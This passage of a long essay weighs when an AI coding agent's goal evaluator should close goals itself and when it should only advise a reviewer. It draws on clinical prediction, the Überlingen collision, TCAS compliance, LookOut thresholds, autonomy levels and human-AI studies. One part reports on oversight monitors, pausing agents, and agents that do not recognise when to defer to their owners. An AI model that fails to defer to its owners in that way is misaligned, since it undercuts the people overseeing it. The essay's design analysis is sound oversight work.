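|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about what random picking would give) | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 88% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 94% |

Overrides improve accuracy only if the signal was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. The reviewer who finds 40 mistakes has some skill, since she finds them four times as often as random picking would, but her overrides still make the record less accurate.

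Better signals leave less room for improvement. If the signal is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, only ten verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who reverses 100 verdicts, including all ten wrong ones, lowers accuracy from 99 to 91 per cent. Even if she catches every mistake, she must reverse fewer than 20 verdicts to improve on the signal.

All this assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which is often untrue when a goal closes. In the release example from the off-switch game, working code was worth 10 and broken code meant a loss of 20. Suppose all 100 reversals change "met" to "not met" and so block a release. The 40 justified reversals avoid losses of 800, and the 60 unjustified ones give up gains of 600. The team is 200 better off overall, even though the reviewer has made the verdicts less accurate.

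More generally, let b be the benefit of correcting a wrong verdict and c the loss from spoiling a correct one. Overriding is worthwhile when the share of wrong verdicts among those reversed is greater than c/(b + c). For blocking a release, that is 10/30, or one third. If a mistaken refusal only delays the release by another turn of the agent, a loss of 1, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Changing "not yet met" to "met" is riskier because a mistake releases broken code, so more than two thirds of the reversed verdicts would have to be wrong. Meehl's high threshold therefore suits overrides that close a goal much better than those that keep it open.

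Software reviewers have another advantage over parole boards, which is that they can often check a doubt before deciding. A board can't watch the next five years first, but an engineer can often run the compiler or open the application. She then either finds a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the signal, or drops her doubt. How well reviewers do in practice is a separate question, which field studies of overrides and a 2026 test of permission prompts have examined.

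### Two instructions over Überlingen

Aviation regulators have faced the same choice with far more at stake. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, or ACAS in international rules. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations' civil aviation agency to its member states, describes how it works. The unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby, normally within about 14 nautical miles, and estimates when they will be closest. If a conflict is developing, it first issues a "traffic advisory" to alert the crew to the other aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, it can issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate to give complementary instructions.

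On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the events. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. For years its management had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while another rested. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, and told the Tupolev to descend.

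At 21:34:56 UTC, the system on the Boeing issued an instruction to descend, and the system on the Tupolev issued one to climb. The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to Zurich at 21:35:19, 13 seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

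The crews' responses were dangerous in combination. Each crew followed an instruction that made sense by itself, but one came from the controller and the other from the collision-avoidance system, and the two were not coordinated. If both crews had followed the system, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing had ignored the system and stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

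Pilots already had guidance on conflicts between a controller's instruction and a resolution advisory (RA). Training objectives that ICAO circulated in 1997 said "the pilot should follow the RA", and its technical guidance warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008), a notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says official US guidance had told crews to respond to advisories immediately since the early 1990s. But ICAO's general rules of the air left the captain responsible for whatever action would best avoid a collision, and mentioned manoeuvres based on advisories only as one such action. BFU concluded that the rules and procedures of ICAO, national authorities, manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

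In January 2001, before Überlingen, two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan, again after a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the system. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) records the changes that followed. Strengthened procedures for pilots became applicable in 2003, and from 27 November that year airlines' operations manuals had to cover the use of the system.

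The current British rule, in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", and is not responsible during that time for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The rule thus allows only serious exceptions and settles the controller's responsibility in advance.

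A resolution advisory is still advisory in the sense used for goals, because it doesn't move the aircraft unless the pilot acts. Regulators left that action to the pilot but removed most of the pilot's discretion to refuse. A team could similarly require an engineer to close a goal whenever the tests pass, unless a listed exception applies.

### How often pilots comply

Even with this rule, pilots often fail to follow advisories. Fortune (2015) reported on a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, based on a sample of more than 800 flights. About 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, and the rate rose to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that crews had not followed 15 per cent of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6 per cent. (IATA is the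 airlines' trade association.)

Radar data showed much lower compliance. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, describes a Eurocontrol study of nine million flight hours that classed only 38 per cent of advisories as followed and 58 per cent as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent.

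The radar figures depend heavily on how and when the analysts measured the response. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, also present results from a second method and still conclude that crews often fly advisories incorrectly. Airbus, citing Eurocontrol, gives a failure rate of more than 40 per cent, lower than the earlier figure of 58 per cent. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but requiring people to follow a signal clearly does not ensure that they will.

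These data don't show how many of the pilots were wrong to depart from the advisory. None of the incidents in the 2015 report led to an accident, and FlightGlobal quotes Eurocontrol as saying that its radar study was "not well placed" to determine whether safety suffered. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the crew could see the other aircraft. A crew can misjudge another aircraft's path or be looking at the wrong one, so a sighting that feels like a broken-leg case may not be one. The FAA describes pilots' readiness to trust their eyes and the controller as dangerous when other traffic is close.

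### Does the cockpit rule suit an agent's goals?

Pilots must follow the system partly because they have little time. A crew with perhaps 25 seconds can't investigate a disagreement between the system and a controller who may not know about the advisory. Closing a goal is rarely so urgent. If the migration finishes at three in the morning, waiting for an engineer delays closing the goal by a few hours, and the agent can stop in the meantime without anyone declaring the goal met. Stopping an agent that is deleting files or spending money can be urgent, but that justifies letting a signal pause the work, not mark it complete.

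The system also has a narrow, measurable aim: to keep two aircraft apart vertically. Vertical distance is very close to what matters for avoiding a collision. Its designers also limited where it applies. It issues no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground, and terrain warnings take priority over it. Some goals for agents are nearly as well defined, such as bringing a page's response time below 120 milliseconds under a specified load. A working TypeScript migration is not, because the tests and the compiler each measure only part of what the team wants. For such a goal, a team could set similar limits, for example by not letting the signal decide when the agent has changed code that no test covers.

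Coordination is another reason for strict compliance in the air. When one aircraft fails to respond, it loses its own protection and leaves the other aircraft's system with fewer options. An engineer who refuses to close a goal usually doesn't interfere with anyone else in this way. But if other agents start work as soon as a goal is marked complete, reopening it could leave them building on code that is about to change. Even then, a person could decide what the goal record contains, as long as the agents all work from that record and wait for the decision.

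Most goals therefore lack the features that justified such a strict rule for pilots. Meehl's argument requires a signal with a known record, but not urgency or coordination. Grove and Meehl thought a clinic could check a formula by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. A team could check its evaluator similarly by inspecting a random sample of the goals it closes. If 270 out of 300 closures were sound, the estimated hit rate would be 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The team would also need to know how often its own reviewers are right about the same goals. It would need to sample some "not yet met" verdicts too, because closures don't include finished work that the evaluator wrongly left open.

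Such a record would eventually become outdated. Recht points out that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the cases change, and that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. A new version of the coding agent may make different mistakes, and a new evaluator may miss different ones. A team that replaces either model every few months would have to repeat the check about as often.

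## The case for matching a signal's authority to the action

Closing the TypeScript migration may only end the agent's run, or it may also send the new code to customers. An engineer might let a test suite stop the agent but never let it trigger the release. On this middle view, a signal should trigger changes that are easy to undo and only advise on those that are hard to undo, even if it is equally accurate about both.

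### Act, ask or do nothing

The logic of this view goes back to a much simpler program, LookOut, which Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Microsoft Research built LookOut as an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting or look at her calendar. It based the estimate on the wording of about 1,000 earlier messages, half relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked her, or went ahead and opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

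Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose at first that LookOut can only act or wait. The threshold for acting is then c/(b + c), the same formula as for overriding a signal, but b is now what the user gains from help she wants and c is what she loses from help she doesn't want. If she loses 1 from an unwanted calendar and gains 3 from a wanted one, LookOut should act whenever the probability that she wants it is above one quarter.

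The threshold depends on the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because she loses more from an unwanted calendar. The threshold falls on a large screen, where the calendar covers less of her work. It also falls when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if LookOut fails to help.

A third option is to ask the user. A question bothers a user who doesn't want help less than an unwanted calendar would, but a user who does want help would rather have it straight away. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants help is middling, so there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still implicitly judging how good or bad each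 outcome is.

LookOut also sensibly did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. If the user ignored a question from LookOut, the question disappeared after a while and LookOut took no action.

### Thresholds for closing a goal

The same reasoning gives a rule for closing goals. Let p be the probability that a goal is met, and suppose that:

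- closing an unfinished goal loses 100;
- leaving a finished goal open loses 10;
- asking a reviewer costs 2, and the reviewer is always right.

These numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Closing the goal automatically loses 100(1 − p) on average, leaving it open loses 10p, and asking always loses 2. Closing beats asking when 100(1 − p) is less than 2, or p is above 0.98. Leaving it open beats asking when 10p is less than 2, or p is below 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.98, the software should ask.

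Now suppose the team can easily undo a wrong closure, so each one loses it only 5. Closing is then better than asking when 5(1 − p) is less than 2, so the upper threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.60. The lower threshold stays at 0.20 because the loss from leaving a finished goal open hasn't changed.

Suppose an evaluator's verdicts of "met" have been right 90 per cent of the time, and asking before closing the migration loses 2. If closing releases the code and a wrong closure loses 100, closing automatically loses 10 on average, so the software should treat the verdict as advice and ask first. If closing only marks the work "ready for review" and a mistake loses 5, closing automatically loses 0.5 on average, so the software should act on the same verdict without asking.

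An action is easy to undo only if somebody finds out in time that it was wrong. Marking work "ready for review" meets this condition almost by definition, since a reviewer will look at the work next. Closing a goal at the end of a long list may not meet it, because people could miss the change, even though reopening the goal takes one click.

Several recent works on AI agents propose similar rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting how much an agent may do alone separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that limit how far a team may automate an action. Reversibility is the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are the severity of the harm, the time available, whether a check independent of the acting model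 exists, and whether an adversary could influence the inputs. Severity and reversibility determine how much harm a wrong closure does. Independent checks and adversaries affect how far a team can trust p. Time determines whether the team can ask for approval at all, since some actions must happen before a competent person could review them.

The loss from asking also depends on when the question comes. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept help with a long message than with a short one, and had LookOut time its offers accordingly. A question about a goal is similarly more disruptive at three in the morning than at ten. With the original losses, asking is not worthwhile at any probability once the loss from asking exceeds about 9.1. That is the expected loss from either closing the goal or leaving it open at p = 0.91, where the choice between them is hardest.

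### When the reviewer misses most mistakes

LookOut's user knew whether she wanted to arrange a meeting, but an engineer may not know whether the migration is finished, in which case her answer may add little to the signal.

Suppose she approves all finished work but spots only one false completion in seven. This rate is illustrative, like the losses, and the rate for real reviewers would have to be measured. The expected loss from asking is now 2 for the request itself plus six sevenths of the expected loss from closing automatically, or about 2 + 86(1 − p). At the original losses, asking beats closing automatically only when p is below 0.86, and beats leaving the goal open only when p is above 0.92. No probability meets both conditions, so the best rule is to close the goal when p is above 0.91 and otherwise leave it open, without ever asking.

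| Loss from a wrong closure | False completions the reviewer spots | Leave open | Ask | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 5 | All | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| 100 | Half | Below 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.96 | Above 0.96 |
| 100 | One in seven | Below 0.91 | Never | Above 0.91 |

When the loss is 100, asking is never worthwhile at any probability unless the reviewer spots more than 22 per cent of false completions. The last row is uncomfortable because it gives the signal more authority over a costly action when the reviewer is worse. The arithmetic is right, but a team can change how it reviews. A slower review that costs 5 and spots 90 per cent of false completions would be worthwhile at probabilities between 0.75 and 0.94. The team might do better to spend its money on fewer, more careful reviews than on a quick approval for every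 goal.

### One-way authority

A team that is sure of the losses but doubts the probability can let a signal pause a run or reopen a goal by itself, but require a person to close a goal. The earlier argument from incomplete goals supports the same rule.

If the metric may only advise, the team gives up automatic closure even when the signal is excellent. For a goal that really has a 99.5 per cent chance of being met, closing automatically loses 0.5 on average and asking loses 2. Over 1,000 such goals, the team loses 1,500 more by asking, the equivalent of 15 wrong closures. That extra loss is reasonable protection if the 99.5 per cent might be wrong, but a waste if the team has good evidence for it.

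The other drawback is false alarms. Suppose each pause loses 2 units of value, because somebody has to look at the run and restart it, and letting a bad run continue loses 100. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble is above 2 per cent. When the chance is just above 2 per cent, about 49 pauses in 50 interrupt a run that was going well. Even a well-made signal will produce these false alarms, because a pause loses so much less than a bad run.

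A monitor that reopens closed goals has the same difficulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 closed goals are unfinished, and the monitor reopens 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the finished ones. It reopens 135 goals, of which 40 are unfinished. If each check uses 2 units and each wrong closure loses 100, the team uses 270 units on checks and avoids losing 4,000. If a wrong closure loses only 5, the monitor saves 200 units, fewer than the checks use, so it isn't worth having. If only 10 of the 1,000 goals are unfinished, it reopens 107, of which 8 are unfinished. At a loss of 100 each, it is still worth having, provided people keep checking properly after a dozen false alarms in a row.

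Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a design study for public bodies and other regulated users, warn that pausing too often, or giving too vague a reason, erodes people's trust in the system. They distinguish two kinds of pause. A *checkpoint* stops the work at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. An *escalation* happens when the agent concludes that it can't or shouldn't go on, for example because its instructions contradict each other. Escalations interrupt people less, but they depend on the agent's judgement of its own limits.

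An agent may be a poor judge of when to stop and ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, run commands and manage files without supervision, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. An agent that pauses only when it gets stuck will keep going when it is confidently doing the wrong thing. A team should therefore let something other than the working agent pause the work, such as a spending limit or a separate monitor, and add checkpoints before steps the team already knows are high-stakes.

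Pausing an agent can also do harm. If it stops halfway through converting a customer database, it may leave half the records in a format that the old program can't read. Pausing at that point could do more damage than letting the conversion finish, so a signal needs different authority at different points in the same run.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Several researchers have tried to turn such choices into a standard scale. The most influential version for language-model agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role:

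1. *Operator.* The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator.* The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. *Consultant.* The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. *Approver.* The agent involves the user only when it can't continue alone or needs approval for a consequential action.
5. *Observer.* The user can watch the agent's activity and switch it off, but has no other control.

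Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent whose model and tools stay the same. Its user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report she would like. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. At level 5, it delivers the finished report. Some earlier schemes tied autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one from 2023 in which higher levels arrive as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues instead leave autonomy to the developer, who can have a very capable agent ask before every step or let a simple one that only does arithmetic run unattended.

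Others have since built on the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts them unchanged. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the scheme describes the user's roles clearly but gives no procedure for choosing a level. Their procedure, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, has two steps. Reviewers first grade what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, which sets an upper limit. They then choose how much it may do, from A1 to A5, based on the possible harm, how easily people can reverse it, and who will answer for it. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the application needs a redesign.

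The important boundary for goal tracking is between A3 and A4. At A3, an agent's action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or a way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal, success criteria and limits beforehand, and the agent may then take irreversible steps without approval. Zheng and colleagues note that mistakes at A4 come more often from design or specification than from execution. They expect most applications to stay at A3 or below.

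Safin and Balta combine Feng's levels with a second scale for what an agent can affect. Near the top of that scale, they separate changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. They insist that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. An engineer's approval, for example, doesn't make a bad release easier to withdraw. With both scales, an agent that only reads and reports can run unattended, while a person orders each step of an agent that can change official records.

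Two other works from 2026 come even closer to distinguishing advisory from decisive signals. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep online services running, grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A system that investigates faults well but changes nothing therefore ranks below a simple controller with advance approval to restart one service. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates its levels from permission to take part in an action, so an agent could have permission to work on a release and still need a person's approval to carry it out.

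Matching authority to the action means setting a level of authority for each state change. In Feng's terms, a Claude Code user in manual mode is an approver of commands but only an observer when the goal closes.

### Objections to levels

Some engineers with long experience of such scales think they make poor design tools. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels and concluded that the studies were counter-productive and had wasted time and money. It argued that planners had misread Sheridan's scale, which was meant as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment, as a series of steps towards more advanced machines. The planners had also assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. But a mission involves many functions, often at the same time, and people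 and computers may divide each one differently from one phase to the next.

The task force also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how well it works with its operator. It proposed that designers look instead at who makes which decisions, from the pilot of one vehicle up to the mission commander, at how roles change during a mission, and at what the whole system loses when it gains a new ability. In one of its examples, as unmanned aircraft became more useful, the military went from expecting 20 continuous patrols to demanding 85, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. Similarly, a team that automates the closing of low-stakes goals may start far more goals and end up with more high-stakes closures to review than before.

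*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, an essay by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues prompted by the report, rejects the idea that autonomy is a single quantity. A machine may be able to manage without help, or it may be free from outside control, and neither implies the other. For example, a coding agent may be able to finish a migration alone but have little freedom because it must ask before each command. The separate scales of Zheng and colleagues meet this objection but make the scheme more complicated.

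Setting authority action by action also avoids the mistake of giving a whole system one level of authority, but it is more open to the complaint that it neglects the operator. The threshold rule describes the reviewer with only two numbers, what she costs and how many mistakes she spots, and both depend heavily on what the software shows her. A team could spend weeks adjusting its thresholds when a clearer list of untested files would have helped the reviewer spot half the false completions instead of one in seven.

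Christopher Wickens, who developed the four-stage model with two colleagues, has defended this way of thinking, though in reply to different critics. In 2017 a journal on cognitive engineering published David Kaber's critique of level schemes, with responses from other specialists. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes the criticism that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) answered that simplifying some parts of his model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

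The model predicts that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines together do better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Its supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), report that an analysis of 18 studies supported it. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood less of what was going on and coped less well with failures.

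Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no such trade-off among professional crews in a nuclear power plant simulation, and concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve had failed to close, but the automated procedures helping the crews kept working. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and had only eight crews in each condition. These are strong objections, but they don't establish that the trade-off exists in complex workplaces, and Wickens and colleagues call the evidence there ambiguous. Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a more practical objection, noted by a reviewer of such methods as early as 1985, that designers need large amounts of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design, to divide work between people and machines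 by calculation.

If the trade-off does hold for software teams, the threshold rule is incomplete because it treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. Engineers who see only the goals that the evaluator is unsure about may lose their sense of what ordinary finished work looks like, which would make them worse at spotting the evaluator's failures. In his response to Kaber, Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". The thresholds, too, are best used as a starting point that a team adjusts when it sees which closures were mistaken.

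### Is the probability right?

The rule works only if p is *calibrated*, meaning that about 98 per cent of the goals given a probability of 0.98 are met. If only 90 per cent are met, each automatic closure loses 10 on average, whereas asking a perfect reviewer would lose 2.

Claude Code's evaluator gives no probability, so a team has to estimate p from a sample of earlier closures, and a single average can mislead. Suppose nine goals in ten are small fixes, for which "met" is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the tenth is a large migration, for which it is right 85 per cent of the time. Overall, "met" is right just over 98 per cent of the time, so the rule would close every goal automatically, and each migration would lose 15 on average.

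The obvious remedy is to keep separate records for different kinds of goal, but this takes a lot of evidence when mistakes could do serious harm. To be 95 per cent confident that more than 98 per cent of closures are sound, a team would have to check a random sample of about 150 and find nothing wrong. For the lower threshold of 60 per cent, six sound closures out of six would be enough. A team can justify automatic closure within days where mistakes do little harm, but for high-stakes goals such as large migrations, the record may be out of date long before the team has seen 150 cases. Until it has the evidence, asking or one-way authority is safer for those goals, provided that the reviewer is good enough to be worth asking.

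### Is the action what it seems?

Someone must also decide beforehand which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since developers can tell an agent to seek approval for such actions, but the agent may not reliably recognise them. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that whether an action can be reversed depends on where the agent works. They contrast a coding agent saving changes to a repository that keeps every earlier version, which is reversible, with an agent sending commands to a chemical process, which is not.

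Even in the reversible example, the loss from a mistake depends on what is connected to the repository. Many companies have software that automatically releases whatever reaches a particular branch. If an engineer sets this up a month after the team classified saving changes as low-stakes, the same action now delivers code to customers. The agent, the evaluator and the threshold have not changed, but a wrong closure now loses 100 instead of 5.

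Misclassifying even a few actions can raise the right threshold a great deal. Suppose the team puts an action in the low-loss class, where a wrong closure should lose 5, but one action in ten in that class actually loses 100. The average loss from a wrong closure is then 14.5, and the threshold for closing automatically should be 0.86 instead of 0.60. If one in twenty is misclassified, the threshold should be about 0.79. A team that suspects its list is incomplete should therefore set its thresholds well above the ones the list implies.

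The team should also go through the list again whenever something changes. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. Most teams won't need an outside body to decide how a migration gets closed, but they could adopt the same renewal rule. An engineer who connects a new system to the goal record would have to check what "complete" now triggers before any signal may set that status again.

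## Do people improve on the signal they review?

How much authority a signal should have depends heavily on the person who reviews it. In the earlier examples, asking a reviewer before closing a high-stakes goal was worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities if she caught every false completion, and never if she caught one in seven. Those rates were assumed, but researchers have measured real ones in simulators, courts and hospitals and, in 2026, among people who supervise AI agents.

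A team needs to know whether a person with a signal does better than the signal alone. Many studies instead compare people who have a signal with people who don't, which is a much easier test to pass. A reviewer who copied every verdict of a good automated evaluator would pass it, even though the evaluator alone would have given the team the same results.

### People with a signal, and the signal alone

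Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so nearly all tested an advisory signal. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

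The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
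|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The kind of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when deciding whether to close a goal, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.27. In open-ended work such as writing, it was ahead by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance.

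The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because a team can rely on the better of the two only if it knows which is better. If the team had to choose one arrangement for both tasks in the table, the AI alone would average 73 per cent, people alone 68 and the two together 79.5. Review can therefore be a worthwhile safeguard while nobody has checked how good the signal is, as is usual with a new evaluator.

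Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis, and the pattern had barely changed. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The agents may have made errors that the researchers' small audits missed. Results also varied so widely between experiments that neither average predicts how a particular team will do.

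Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it suggests a sensible way to divide the review of the TypeScript migration. The compiler could determine whether every module compiles, and an engineer could judge only whether the result is what the team wanted.

Trials with doctors have gone much the same way. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three that used language models. In the first, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, on decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not reliably do better than AI alone in either the second or the third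 trial.

### Taking good advice and refusing bad

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer to each question, with its cited sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent (608 of 736 answers).

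The published counts imply that the model alone would have been right 644 times (87.5 per cent). The doctors kept a correct answer 31 times when the model was wrong, but ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when it was right. If they had always accepted the model's answer, they would have got 36 more questions right.

The doctors did not follow the model blindly. They took its advice 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and refused it 65 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These refusals varied greatly with the sources the model cited. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support it. The groups are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the same thing could easily happen with agents.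 Claude Code's evaluator gives a short reason with every verdict, and a plausible reason may persuade an engineer whether or not the verdict is right.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, or to miss a problem that the automation fails to flag. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of these participants had skipped at least some of the information they needed to check the diagnosis. The tendency was stronger among participants who had never seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues' own results suggest that people also follow wrong advice because they dismiss contradictory information or look at it without taking it in.

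Experienced reviewers are better at resisting a wrong signal, but it can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

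Other studies have found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations. That figure includes observations where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists caught a mistake. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group consisting mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study who relied on AI very little. Because the results vary so much, a team can't assume that another group's rate applies to its own reviewers.

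### Where the machine starts to choose

People may also have to work without the automation, for example when an evaluator model is unavailable and an engineer must judge the migration herself. In 2014, Wickens and colleagues tested their lumberjack prediction on such failures in an analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it acts at a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or has more authority at a given stage.

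Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ranked the versions within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. They then ranked people's performance with each version, counting two versions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that ranges from −1 when one order is the reverse of the other to +1 when the orders match exactly.

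The average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. With performance after the automation broke down, it was −0.34 across nine experiments. The lumberjack effect predicts this trade-off, but rank correlations show only how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much.

Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. A monitor that reports three uncompiled modules only analyses information, while an evaluator that recommends closing the goal also selects an action.

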